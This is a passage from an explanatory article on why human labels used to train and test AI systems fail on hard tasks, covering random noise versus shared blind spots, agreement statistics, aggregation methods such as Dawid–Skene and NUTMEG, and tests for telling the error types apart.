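# Random Inconsistency or Shared Blind Spots? Why Human Supervision Fails on Hard Tasks

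## What does it mean for human supervision to fail at random or systematically?

Developers of AI systems train models partly on people's judgements and later test the models against people's answers. A *labeler* is anyone who provides these judgements or answers, from a crowdworker to a professor of mathematics. Labelers make mistakes, and on hard tasks they can make many. The harm depends heavily on whether they make the same ones. Pooling several judgements tends to cancel out mistakes that vary from labeler to labeler, but mistakes that most labelers share remain, however many people a developer hires.

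### How human judgements enter training and testing

Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, sort data annotation into labeling (naming the plant in a photograph), evaluation (scoring an essay, or picking the better of two AI responses) and production (writing a caption for a video). Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method for shaping chatbots, centres on evaluation. In the usual set-up, which Lambert describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a labeler reads two responses to the same prompt and marks which is better, often on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. Some developers also collect scores from 1 to 5 for single responses, or a thumbs up or down from ordinary users. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict these preferences, and adjust the chatbot towards responses that the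 reward model rates highly. The preferred response need not be correct, since both may be wrong and the labeler is then choosing the less bad one.

One bad label does more damage in testing than in training. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions, each with a *reference answer* that the benchmark's makers recorded as correct, and a model's score is the share of questions on which it matches those answers. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) points out that near-equivalent pairs of responses may still be usable as training data, where noise averages out over many examples, but they make poor test items because each label counts as the truth.

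AI systems now do a growing share of this judging. The publisher Manning says AI-generated data is increasingly replacing human annotation in training, and Lambert says nobody outside the companies knows what mix of human and AI preferences was used to train the latest models. But someone still has to establish that the AI's judgments are good.

Lambert traces the appeal of comparisons to an old intuition that telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one. That advantage shrinks on hard tasks. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gives the example of judges who cannot tell from reading a program whether it will run. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), written by researchers at the same institute, distinguishes crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on what counts as success, from fuzzy ones,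 where reasonable experts may differ. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as whether a picture contains a bus. Others are hard to judge, and the paper's historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed light must travel through. The paper uses "hard to supervise" only for tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. This definition leaves open the empirical question of whether difficulty in general produces shared errors or scattered ones, which needs more exact terms.

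### Noise, blind spots and where they come from

*Noise* is error that varies at random, either between labelers or between occasions for one labeler, and averaging reduces it. Olivier Sibony, who wrote the book *Noise* (2021) with Daniel Kahneman and Cass Sunstein, gave an example in an interview with McKinsey Quarterly. When several people estimate how long it will take to redecorate a kitchen, the spread in their estimates is noise. Nearly all of the estimates are also too low, and that average shortfall is bias, which averaging more estimates does not remove.

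A *blind spot* is an item, or a kind of item, on which most labelers err in the same direction. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, but the capital is Harrisburg. Prelec and colleagues suggest that most respondents recall only that Philadelphia is a large, historic city in Pennsylvania and infer that it is the capital. Those who were wrong were about as confident as those who were right, so weighting the votes by confidence did not correct the answer.

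"Random" and "systematic" describe how mistakes are distributed across a pool of labelers, not why any one person made them. A *slip* is a mistake by someone who could have answered correctly and who recognises it when shown, like a diner who adds up the bill and writes 54 for 45. The annotation teams that Harvey and colleagues interviewed attributed many such mistakes to fatigue, or to shortcuts such as judging a text's sentiment by its keywords. Slips are usually scattered across labelers, but many people can make the same one. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", then recognise the mistake when someone mentions Noah.

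A *capability limit* is the point past which a labeler cannot reach the right answer with the time and tools given. For example, someone who knows no Hungarian and has no dictionary cannot tell which of two Hungarian translations is more faithful, however carefully they compare them.

An *ill-posed item* has no single right answer as written. Asked whether a tomato is a fruit or a vegetable, a botanist and a cook will answer differently, and neither will be wrong. Harvey and colleagues distinguish several kinds of ill-posed item: those with instructions that leave the answer open, those with too little information in the data to settle it, and those that depend on the labeler's own values. Averaging the answers to such items cannot produce the right one, because there is no single right answer, though the disagreement is easy to mistake for noise.

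Lack of ability can produce either random or systematic errors, so noise and lack of ability are not mutually exclusive explanations for a bad label. Someone who knows no Hungarian may choose between two translations by tossing a coin, which produces random errors. More likely, that person will rely on a cue, such as the longer translation looking more thorough. If everyone in the pool relies on the same cue, they will all be wrong whenever the shorter translation is the faithful one. The common biases Lambert lists in preference data look like cues of this kind: length, formatting, the opening words of a response, and agreement with what the user already believes. So a developer who finds that labelers lacked the ability to judge a task does not yet know whether hiring more of them would help.

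### Splitting an error into its parts

For numerical scores the distinction has an exact form. Take the gap between each score and the true value, square it, and average the squares. The result is the mean squared error, and it splits into three parts:

mean squared error = bias² + variance between labelers + variance within a labeler

For a given item, bias is the average error of the whole pool of labelers. Variance between labelers is how much their typical scores differ. Variance within a labeler is how much one person's scores change from one occasion to the next.

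Suppose a mathematical proof deserves 70 marks out of 100. Panel A scores it 60, 80, 60 and 80. Panel B scores it 80 four times. Every score from both panels is off by 10 marks, so both have a mean squared error of 100.

| | Scores | Bias² | Variance | Mean squared error | Error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A | 60, 80, 60, 80 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Panel B | 80, 80, 80, 80 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10 |

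Averaging removes panel A's error completely but leaves panel B's unchanged. Panel A's errors cancel exactly only because of the numbers chosen for this example. If each score were an independent coin toss between 60 and 80, the average of four scores would typically miss the true mark by about 5, and the average of a hundred by about 1. Panel B's average would miss by 10 however many scores it included. Anyone who did not know the true mark would also think panel B was the better panel.

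Panel A's variance could have come about in two ways. Perhaps it consists of two labelers who each marked the proof twice, a strict one who gave 60 both times and a lenient one who gave 80 both times. Then all of the variance lies between labelers, and asking the strict marker again is a waste of money. Or perhaps each gave 60 on one day and 80 on another, in which case it all lies within them and a second reading by the same person is worth as much as a reading by someone new. In general, if *n* labelers each judge an item *k* times, the expected squared error of their average is

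bias² + (variance between labelers)/*n* + (variance within a labeler)/(*nk*)

Repeat readings by the same people shrink only the last term, and nothing in the formula shrinks the first. Hai-Jew (2023), in *Book review*, quotes *Noise* on an experiment by Edward Vul and Harold Pashler, who found that asking oneself the same question twice gives roughly a tenth of the benefit of a second person's opinion, which suggests how the two variances compare. The benefit grew when people waited before guessing again, so memory of the first answer was part of the reason a second guess helped so little.

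"Bias" here is a property of the whole pool of markers. A strict marker is biased as an individual, but if the pool also contains lenient markers, that strictness counts as noise and averages out. If the developer recruits every marker from one strict department, the same strictness becomes the pool's bias. Whether an error is random or systematic therefore depends partly on whom the developer hires.

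Noise is also easier to measure than bias. Hai-Jew reports from the book that measuring noise takes only several judgements of the same problem, while measuring bias requires knowing the true value. On hard tasks, the labelers are usually there to supply that value.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) applies the decomposition to real labels. It analysed 500 pairs of sentences for which four annotators had judged whether one sentence followed from the other, and estimated how much the chance of an error varied across items, annotators and rounds of labeling. Items varied most, with a standard deviation of 0.74 on the model's log-odds scale, against 0.30 for annotators and 0.22 for rounds. Errors clustered on particular items, which we would not expect if mistakes were purely random. But the study had to count any departure from the annotators' consensus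 as an error, so if all four had agreed on a wrong label, it would have counted four correct answers. It can therefore show that some items are much harder than others, but not how many of them are blind spots.

### Right-or-wrong judgements and item accuracy

Many judgements in AI training are simply right or wrong rather than scores, such as a labeler's judgement that response A is better than B or that a proof is valid. The useful quantity is then the *item accuracy*, *p*, which is the probability that a labeler drawn at random from the pool judges a particular item correctly. It depends on both the item and the pool, and it can differ greatly between items.

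The error in judgements that are either correct or incorrect also splits into bias and variance. If we score a correct judgement as 1 and an incorrect one as 0, the true value is always 1, and the mean squared error equals the error rate, 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability of a correct judgement. This error is the sum of a squared bias of (1 − *p*)² and a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). Variance makes up most of the error at *p* = 0.8 (0.16 of 0.20), while squared bias makes up nearly all of it at *p* = 0.1 (0.81 of 0.90).

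On a two-way choice, pooling the judgements means taking a vote, and a vote rounds the average to the nearer answer. Everything then turns on whether *p* is above or below one half. With eleven independent labelers, the majority is right about 92% of the time if *p* is 0.7 and about 8% of the time if *p* is 0.3. Pure guessing sits on the boundary at *p* = 0.5, where extra labelers never find the answer, though an evenly split vote at least warns that nobody knows it. (With more than two options the threshold moves. The correct answer can win with 40% of the votes if the other 60% scatter.)

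A labeler's overall accuracy is not enough to tell whether their errors are random or systematic. Suppose the labelers in two pools are each right 80% of the time. If those in the first pool have an 80% chance of being right on every item, a majority vote among enough of them will correct nearly every error. If those in the second are almost always right on four items in five and almost always wrong on the fifth, voting will correct almost none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states the general result in terms of the circumstances that voters share, such as their evidence, concepts and methods. It calls these circumstances "truth-conducive" for a problem if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and "misleading" if each is more likely to be wrong. As the group grows, its chance of being right approaches the share of problems with truth-conducive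 circumstances, plus half the share on which voters are at chance. For the second pool that limit is 80%, the same as a single labeler's accuracy.

Experts can be right less than half the time without reasoning badly. Prelec and colleagues asked art professionals to place twentieth-century artworks in price bands. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of correctly pricing it above $30,000, and a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. Each professional knew that expensive works are rare and sensibly leaned towards a low price. The vote then counted this shared knowledge once for each panel member.

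### Why the difference matters

The two failures call for different repairs. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from UK AISI, says that a system that puts questions to a human judge can overcome noise by sampling enough answers, but must ask different questions to get around a systematic error. Money spent on the wrong repair is largely wasted. Lambert puts the price of a smaller contract for preference data at about $500,000. A team that pays as much again to have a second labeler judge every pair will halve the noise variance in its averaged labels, but will not reduce its labelers' shared bias toward long answers. Harvey and colleagues cite a study of annotation managers who treated widespread disagreement as carelessness, rejected large numbers of annotators and refused to pay them. Where the task itself was ambiguous, the replacements would have faced the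 same ambiguity. The opposite mistake, hiring scarce specialists to fix errors caused only by fatigue, is also expensive.

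## What can agreement between labelers prove?

A developer without an answer key can still compare labelers with one another. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) describes the usual routine. Two or more people label the same sample, the developer measures how often they agree, and everyone revises the guidelines until agreement is high enough. Then one person labels each remaining item. The developer thus judges the quality of the whole dataset by agreement on a sample, and Passonneau and Carpenter note that developers give little attention to whether that sample was representative.

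### Raw agreement, kappa and alpha

*Agreement* is the share of items on which two labelers give the same judgement. Suppose two mathematicians, A and B, each mark the same 100 proofs as valid or invalid.

| | B: valid | B: invalid |
|---|---|---|
| A: valid | 40 | 20 |
| A: invalid | 10 | 30 |

They agree on 70 proofs out of 100, but they would agree on many even if neither had read a line. A marks 60% of the proofs valid and B marks 50%. Two people marking at random at those rates would both write "valid" 30% of the time and both write "invalid" 20% of the time, which makes 50% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, measures how far the labelers got beyond that:

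kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In this example, kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

Krippendorff's alpha has the same purpose as kappa. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, which is calculated from everyone's labels pooled together rather than from each labeler's own rates. For the proofs, alpha is also about 0.4. Alpha is more flexible than kappa because it can handle any number of labelers and missing labels, and on a numerical scale it can count small differences as less disagreement than large ones. Social scientists commonly rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.8. Passonneau and Carpenter call such cut-offs rather arbitrary, and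 sampling error can easily move a result from one side of a cut-off to the other. If two labelers agree on 68 of 100 items and chance agreement is one half, kappa is 0.36, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.18 to 0.54.

A low kappa does not prove that the labels are bad, because kappa also depends on how common each answer is. Suppose two labelers are each right 90% of the time, on valid and invalid proofs alike, and err independently. They agree on 82% of proofs. If half the proofs are valid, their kappa is 0.64. If 95% are valid, chance agreement rises to 76% and their kappa falls to 0.25, although their accuracy has not changed. Passonneau and Carpenter give a more extreme version in which kappa drops just below zero.

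### Why high agreement does not prove accuracy

A high kappa does not prove that the labels are good either, because two labelers who make the same mistake agree. Take a two-way choice with item accuracy *p*. Two labelers agree if both are right or both are wrong, so for independent judgements

agreement = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

For *p* = 0.8, agreement is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. For *p* = 0.2, it is 0.04 + 0.64, which is also 0.68. If the two answers are equally common, kappa is 0.36 in both cases. Yet a majority vote among enough labelers would get nearly every item right when *p* = 0.8 and nearly every item wrong when *p* = 0.2. A dataset can also mix the two kinds of item in any proportion without changing the agreement figure. If a developer knows only that agreement is 0.68, labeler accuracy could be anywhere from 20% to 80%. Collecting more labels would make the agreement estimate more precise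 but would not narrow that range.

Most developers would dismiss the lower half of the range because they assume competent people are right more often than not, which is usually reasonable as a claim about averages. But labelers who are accurate on average can still have blind spots, and the agreement figures don't reveal them. Passonneau and Carpenter mention a corpus one of them helped build, in which labelers marking names in a text tended to miss the same hard-to-spot ones. As a result, the labelers agreed on wrong labels more often than they would have if their mistakes had been independent.

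Disagreement is better evidence. When two labelers disagree on a two-way choice that has one right answer, exactly one of them is wrong. When they agree, both are right or both are wrong. Therefore

average error rate = half the disagreement rate + the share of items on which both are wrong

The last term cannot be negative, so the average error rate is at least half the disagreement rate. At 0.68 agreement, labelers disagree on 32% of items, so their average error rate is at least 16%. The range above implied a minimum of 20% because it assumed that labelers err independently and are equally accurate on each item. The 16% bound holds without either assumption. It also holds with more than two options, because at least one labeler is wrong whenever two disagree.

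Agreement sets no comparable upper limit on error, because labelers who agree on every item may be right about all of them or none of them. When two labelers choose between two options, their agreement rate determines their average accuracy only if it is zero. In that case, exactly one of them is right on each item, so their average accuracy is 50%.

The bound assumes that a right answer exists, so it does not apply to ill-posed items. For example, labelers often disagree about which of two chatbot responses is better, but their disagreement proves a minimum error rate only if one response really is better.

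### Estimating reliability without an answer key

An agreement figure cannot show which of two labelers is the better one. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, offered a way to find out. They were working on patient records, where several doctors may record different answers and nobody knows the true one. Their method estimates the truth and each observer's reliability together:

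1. Guess the true answer to each item, for instance from the share of votes for each option.
2. Treat those guesses as correct and draw up a *confusion matrix* for each labeler, a table of how often that person gives each label for each true answer. Also estimate how common each true answer is.
3. Work out the true answers again, this time using the confusion matrices to decide how much each person's label counts.
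4. Return to step 2 with the new answers, and stop when the estimates no longer change.

Step 3 uses Bayes' rule. It multiplies how common *k* is by each labeler's chance of giving the label they gave if *k* were the true answer. The probability that *k* is the true answer is proportional to this product.

Passonneau and Carpenter applied the method to the meanings of words in sentences, and one of their examples shows how it can overrule a majority vote. Suppose a word has a rare sense, used 20% of the time, and a common sense, used the other 80%. Two labelers choose the rare sense for one sentence, and a third chooses the common one. According to their confusion matrices, the first two recognise the rare sense 75% and 65% of the time, but they also wrongly choose it for 40% and 30% of sentences that use the common sense. The third labeler recognises the rare sense 90% of the time and the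 common sense 80% of the time.

rare sense: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975

common sense: 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768

Dividing each by their sum gives the rare sense a probability of 11%, despite its two votes out of three.

The Dawid–Skene method therefore lets a developer correct for a labeler's consistent bias. A person who labels at random has no influence on the result, and even one who is nearly always wrong provides useful information once the matrix records their errors. Passonneau and Carpenter collected labels from up to 25 crowdworkers per item for 45 words, at less than half the cost of using trained labelers. The method assigned most items a label with high estimated certainty, even for words on which the trained labelers had agreed poorly. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compared the method with majority voting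 in a simulation with twelve labelers, including two adversarial ones. The labelers missed positives more often than they raised false alarms. With three labels per item, majority voting recovered 79.4% of the true labels and Dawid–Skene recovered 88.1%.

### What happens on a shared blind spot

The method assumes that labelers err independently given the true answer. If a proof is invalid, one labeler missing the flaw must not make another more likely to miss it. Shared blind spots violate this assumption by definition.

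Suppose five labelers judge 100 proofs, half of them valid. Four go by how thorough a proof looks and get the same 20 wrong, ten valid and ten invalid. The fifth checks every step and gets all 100 right. The four decide the initial majority vote, so when the method measures accuracy against that vote, they look 100% accurate and the fifth looks only 80% accurate. The method then weights the labelers by these estimates, gets the same answers again, and stops. The developer ends up with 20 wrong labels, all marked as near certain, and a reliability table that ranks the best labeler last. In the Philadelphia example from the previous section, the people who knew that the capital is Harrisburg would also be rated less reliable.

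A better starting guess would not fix the method, because it assumes that labelers err independently, and under that assumption the wrong explanation fits the labels far better. If the majority is right, one person made 20 mistakes. A labeler with a 20% error rate has a probability of 0.8⁸⁰ × 0.2²⁰, or about 10⁻²², of erring on exactly those 20 proofs and no others. If the fifth labeler is right, four people made exactly the same 20 mistakes. Under independence, the probability of that is the fourth power of the first figure, which makes the labels about 10⁶⁵ times less probable. Adding more labelers who judge by appearance would widen the gap.

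Medical statisticians have known about this problem for decades, since they use the same kind of model to assess diagnostic tests when no definitive test exists. Tests often err together, because they measure the same biomarker or because all of them may do worse when the disease is mild (*Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, 2024). In *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests*, Torrance (1994) found that when two observers err together, both appear more accurate than they are, and a third who errs independently appears less accurate.

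AI judges that share training data have the same weakness. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves that a method that assumes the judges err independently can mislabel a constant fraction of items no matter how many judges vote, even if every judge is better than chance. The judges sometimes make the same mistake together, and the method treats their agreement as decisive evidence.

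The obvious fix is to model the dependence between judges. Balasubramanian and colleagues show that this can work remarkably well in principle. In one of their examples, each judge alone is no better than a coin toss, but the judges mostly vote the same way when the true answer is "yes" and split when it is "no". Near-unanimity in either direction is therefore a sign of "yes", and a rule that uses this pattern becomes almost perfect as the number of judges grows. Their method also outperformed the standard ones on three real datasets covering relevance, toxicity and summaries. However, the proof assumes that the true pattern of dependence is known in advance, and learning that pattern from votes alone can be impossible.

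Three labelers answering a yes-or-no question can produce eight patterns of votes, and the frequencies of these patterns supply seven independent numbers. The Dawid–Skene model already uses all seven to estimate how common "yes" is and two error rates for each labeler, so none are left to estimate even one correlation between labelers. Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021), in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, ran into this problem with veterinary tests. Once they added terms for dependence, the model no longer had a unique solution, and they had to devise a procedure to limit the number of quantities they estimated. More labelers supply more patterns, but the analyst must still choose what form the dependence takes, and *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* (2023) found that this choice affects the accuracy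 estimates.

Another repair is to let items differ in difficulty. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes a model of this kind called GLAD, in which

chance of a correct label = 1 / (1 + e^(−ability × easiness))

In GLAD, everyone is guessing when an item's easiness is zero. When easiness is negative, labelers with positive ability are wrong more often than right, and the most able are wrong most often, so the model can represent a blind spot. But on a two-way choice, swapping an item's true answer and reversing the sign of its easiness leaves the predicted labels unchanged. An easy item with answer A and a blind spot with answer B therefore produce the same labels. The analyst can choose between them only by assuming, before seeing the labels, that able people are usually right.

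### Separating mistakes from differences of opinion

Dawid–Skene and GLAD also assume that each item has one true answer. The framework from Chew and colleagues drops that assumption. It models item difficulty, each labeler's stable tendencies, and the noise of a particular occasion, but it also lets the true answer vary from person to person around a shared reading. In their example, two people may consistently disagree about whether "You're being ridiculous" is offensive without either being mistaken.

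Chew and colleagues tested whether their 500 sentence pairs had one truth or several by scoring the labels against two standards. The first, described in the previous section, counted any departure from the consensus as an error, and errors varied far more between items than between labelers. The second used a review two months after the labeling, in which the four labelers judged their own and one another's labels and written explanations without knowing whose they were. A label counted as an error only if the person who had given it rejected their own explanation. By this standard, errors hardly varied between items (a standard deviation of 0.05) but varied a great deal between labelers (1.19). Ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of an error against the consensus, but about a third lower odds of an error by the labeler's own later judgement. Much of what looked like error was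 people holding to a reading that others did not share, and the study concludes that several truths describe the task better than one.

Some of these figures are less reliable than they look. The differences between labelers come from only four people. The study called an item ambiguous if the labelers had accepted more than one label for it, so this definition partly created the link between ambiguity and departures from the consensus. The estimate of situational noise compares two ways of scoring a single label, so it does not measure whether a labeler would give the same item the same label twice.

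The larger problem is that a labeler's later review catches slips but not misconceptions. Someone who wrongly believes that one sentence follows from another will probably still believe it two months later, so the data will look the same as if the labeler had a legitimate alternative reading. Chew and colleagues also found that some pairs of labelers were especially likely to accept each other's explanations. They acknowledge that such a pair might share a perspective, but might equally share a crude rule, such as treating sentences with many words in common as related, or might both be novices among experts. A developer would need to know something about the right answers or the labelers to tell these cases apart.

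*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) presents a method that uses information about the labelers, aiming to discard careless labels and keep systematic disagreement. The developer first sorts the labelers into groups, for example by age or education. The model assumes that each group has its own true answer to each item. It also assumes that, on each item, a labeler either gives their group's answer or carelessly picks a label according to personal habit. From the labels, NUTMEG estimates each group's answers and how often each person is careless.

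Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on simulated data with known answers. They created 150 labelers, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority, and had five of them label each of 500 items. As the two groups disagreed on more items, Dawid–Skene and the other standard methods got steadily worse at recovering the minority's answers, while NUTMEG recovered most of them. Its estimates of how careful each labeler was correlated with the true values at 0.81, compared with 0.58 for MACE, the closest earlier method. But NUTMEG needs enough labels from each group. When the minority made up 30% of the pool, five labels per item gave 92% accuracy on the minority's answers, but at 10%, even fifteen labels per item gave lower accuracy.

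Results on real labels were mixed. Ivey and colleagues trained models on NUTMEG's output and tested how well they predicted the labels of new people from each group. These models did better than models trained on conventionally pooled labels at rating politeness, but no better at rating offensiveness. Predicting people's labels is a suitable test for matters of taste, but it would not show whether anyone was right about a proof.

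On factual tasks, NUTMEG partly protects labelers who are right when the majority is wrong. If a developer records which labelers are specialists, and the specialists agree with one another, the method can keep their answer even when they are heavily outnumbered. But a lone specialist grouped with everyone else would still look careless. And because the model assumes that a careful labeler always gives the group's true answer, it treats a misconception shared by a whole group as that group's truth. If specialists and generalists give different answers about a proof, NUTMEG can report both but cannot determine which is correct.

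## Which tests separate noise from blind spots?

A developer cannot tell from a single round of labels whether labelers agree because they are right or because they share a mistake. The developer can learn more by changing one labeling condition, such as the number of labelers or the time they have, and checking how the errors change. None of the tests below distinguishes every kind of error, and several require items with trustworthy reference answers.

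### Ask the same labeler again

A developer can measure noise within a labeler by putting old items back into their queue after a delay, with the first answers hidden. A labeler who guesses on a two-way choice will give the same answer about half the time, while one with a settled view, right or wrong, will nearly always repeat it. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people compare the same chatbot responses again after three days. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons, so a good part of their stated preferences was noise.

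Consistent answers may reflect a shared blind spot, but they may also be correct or come from personal habits that differ between labelers and average out. Comparing each labeler's consistency on retest with the agreement between labelers helps to identify such habits. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale. When a pair came back much later in reversed order, no rating moved by more than one point. Yet Krippendorff's alpha between different people was only 0.37 for overall similarity. The two figures are not directly comparable, since alpha penalises one-point differences, but they suggest that each rater had a stable standard and that the standards differed. Adding raters would help in that case, but repeat ratings from the same people would not. When retest consistency and agreement are both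 high, the labelers are either mostly right or wrong together, and this test cannot distinguish the two.

Memory inflates consistency if the delay between labeling rounds is short. An unchanged layout does too, because a labeler who always picks the response on the left will look perfectly reliable unless someone swaps the two responses. Changed labels can also mislead, because the changes are not always random. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label the causal function of each, then repeat the task months later. The expert divided the texts in much the same places but labeled the segments differently. The new labels followed much the same sequence of functions, starting one step away. Simply counting changed labels would have misclassified this orderly shift as noise.

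### Add labelers and plot the accuracy of the majority

On items with known answers, a developer can form groups of one, three, five and more labelers and plot how often the majority is right. If labelers are independent and each is right with probability *p*, a majority of five is right when exactly three, exactly four or all five of them are:

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to choose which labelers are right. For *p* = 0.65, the terms are 0.336, 0.312 and 0.116, which add up to 76%. For *p* = 0.40, they are 0.230, 0.077 and 0.010, which add up to 32%.

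| Labelers | *p* = 0.65 on every item | *p* = 0.40 on every item | Mixed: *p* = 0.8 on 60% of items, 0.3 on 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 40% | 60% |
| 5 | 76% | 32% | 63% |
| 25 | 94% | 15% | 61% |

The last column, which uses a mixture from *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (Liu, 2026), looks more like real datasets. Accuracy rises at first and then falls back towards 60%. Two extra voters can change a result only if it was decided by one vote, so items with *p* close to one half take longest to settle. The items at 0.8 soon reach nearly perfect accuracy, while the blind spots at 0.3, which are closer to one half, keep getting worse. With other mixtures, accuracy can dip and then recover.

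A developer who sees accuracy improve from one labeler to five cannot assume that twenty-five will do better. Liu proves that five labels per item are enough to estimate the accuracy of majority votes of up to five labels, but in general not of larger votes, however many items the developer adds.

The curve can also fail to show blind spots at all. Suppose labelers toss a coin on every item in one dataset, while in another they have *p* = 0.9 on half the items and 0.1 on the rest. Both curves stay flat at 50%. The votes on individual items distinguish the two cases, because they split about evenly in the first dataset and about nine to one in the second.

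Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, found a real case in which adding votes led to more missed cancerous cells. Students judged whether images of white blood cells showed cancerous "blast" cells. In blocks where a quarter of the images showed blasts, larger groups missed fewer of them. In a second experiment, where only 10% of images showed blasts, the average student missed 51.1% of them, and the miss rate rose as groups grew from one to seven. The students knew how rare blasts were and leaned towards "no", much as the art professionals in Prelec and colleagues' study leaned towards low prices. False alarms fell as the groups grew. Developers should plot each type of item separately, because a plot of overall accuracy could easily have hidden the rise in misses.

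A curve that rises slowly is weaker evidence. If any two labelers' votes have a correlation of γ, then according to *Odds Law* (2026) the vote share of *n* labelers is about as stable as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)γ)

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand labelers are worth about ten. But as long as the influences they share never push *p* below one half, the majority still converges on the truth.

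Another way to look for shared errors is to count how often several labelers are all wrong. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, did this on three existing datasets. Groups of three people labeling small photographs were all wrong 39 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. The figure was 2.7 times both for people judging emotions in video clips and for forecasters.

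These multiples measure how strongly errors cluster on particular items. Difficulty alone can cause such clustering, so the multiples do not establish blind spots. Suppose labelers are always right on half the items and each toss a coin on the other half. Each is wrong 25% of the time, so if their errors were independent, three labelers would all be wrong on 1.6% of items. They will actually all be wrong on 6.25%, four times as many, even though *p* never falls below one half.

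When a question has more than two options, it also helps to look at which wrong answers labelers choose, because random guesses scatter while a shared misconception leads labelers to the same wrong option. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that AI models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Agreement on an option marked wrong can also mean that the answer key is mistaken, so it is worth checking the key first.

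### Give labelers more time, pay, tools or expertise

More time and higher pay mainly help people avoid mistakes they can notice. If errors fall, many of them were slips, but if they persist, the labelers probably lack knowledge or a tool, or hold a mistaken belief. The developer should change one thing at a time, because if someone judging Hungarian translations gets an extra hour and a dictionary together, nobody will know which one helped.

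Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested whether higher pay reduces bias. They gave 1,236 college students in Nairobi problems that often produce biased answers, for instance because people ignore how common something is or stick too close to a number they have just seen. The highest payments were a hundred times the standard ones and exceeded a month's income. Students who could earn them took 40% longer to respond, but their answers improved only slightly or not at all. Errors that persist despite this much effort are unlikely to be slips.

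If paying people for accuracy reduces their errors, those errors were not necessarily random. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people who could consult AI advice answered more questions correctly when accuracy earned them money, likely because they relied less on the AI. Everyone who follows the same bad advice makes the same mistake, so pay probably reduced a shared error. Extra effort separates errors people can avoid from those they can't, but people can share either kind. For example, many people make the slip about Moses and the ark, though nearly everyone can avoid it by slowing down.

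Extra effort can fail to help AI judges too. Beaumaster and Schrater asked Claude Opus 5.5 to work out which convention a teammate was following in the card game Hanabi. At maximum reasoning effort, the model produced 13 times as much text per answer, but its accuracy stayed at 87% on teammates it had evidence about. Three copies of the model were equivalent to only 1.1 independent judges at either effort setting.

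A developer can test for a capability limit by giving labelers a tool, such as a dictionary, or by having specialists do the task. If the errors disappear, the original labelers could not have done the task unaided. But to know that the errors are gone, the developer needs some reason to trust the specialists over the original labelers. Otherwise, the test shows only that the two groups disagree. Specialists who trained together may also share blind spots of their own.

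### Show the labeler the reference answer

In one test, the developer shows labelers the reference answer with its explanation and asks whether they stand by their own. Someone who made a slip will usually retract at once. Someone with a misconception may defend it, or may give it up if the explanation supplies a missing fact. If the question is ill-posed, a labeler can often describe a reading under which both answers are right. GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, asked experts for retractions of this kind.

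The main danger is that labelers may defer to an official answer even when it is wrong, and those who guessed have no view to defend. A sensible control is to include some false reference answers with persuasive explanations. If labelers retract just as readily for those, their retractions in response to correct answers are not useful evidence. Asking labelers to explain what they got wrong also helps, because someone who is just being polite will struggle to do it.

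In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) ran a version with no official answer to defer to. Four annotators returned to 500 sentence pairs and judged their own and one another's explanations, in the review that Chew and colleagues later analysed. They upheld 89% of their own explanations. On 188 pairs, at least one label was no longer defended by anyone who had chosen it.

Even after the annotators withdrew these labels, each pair still had an average of 1.5 different labels. Keeping only the labels that most of the other annotators accepted still left an average of 1.28. If two incompatible labels both pass these checks, the item is probably ill-posed. Ordinary data should contain less ambiguity, because the researchers drew their pairs from a set on which earlier labelers had disagreed.

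### Plant errors, or have experts mark them

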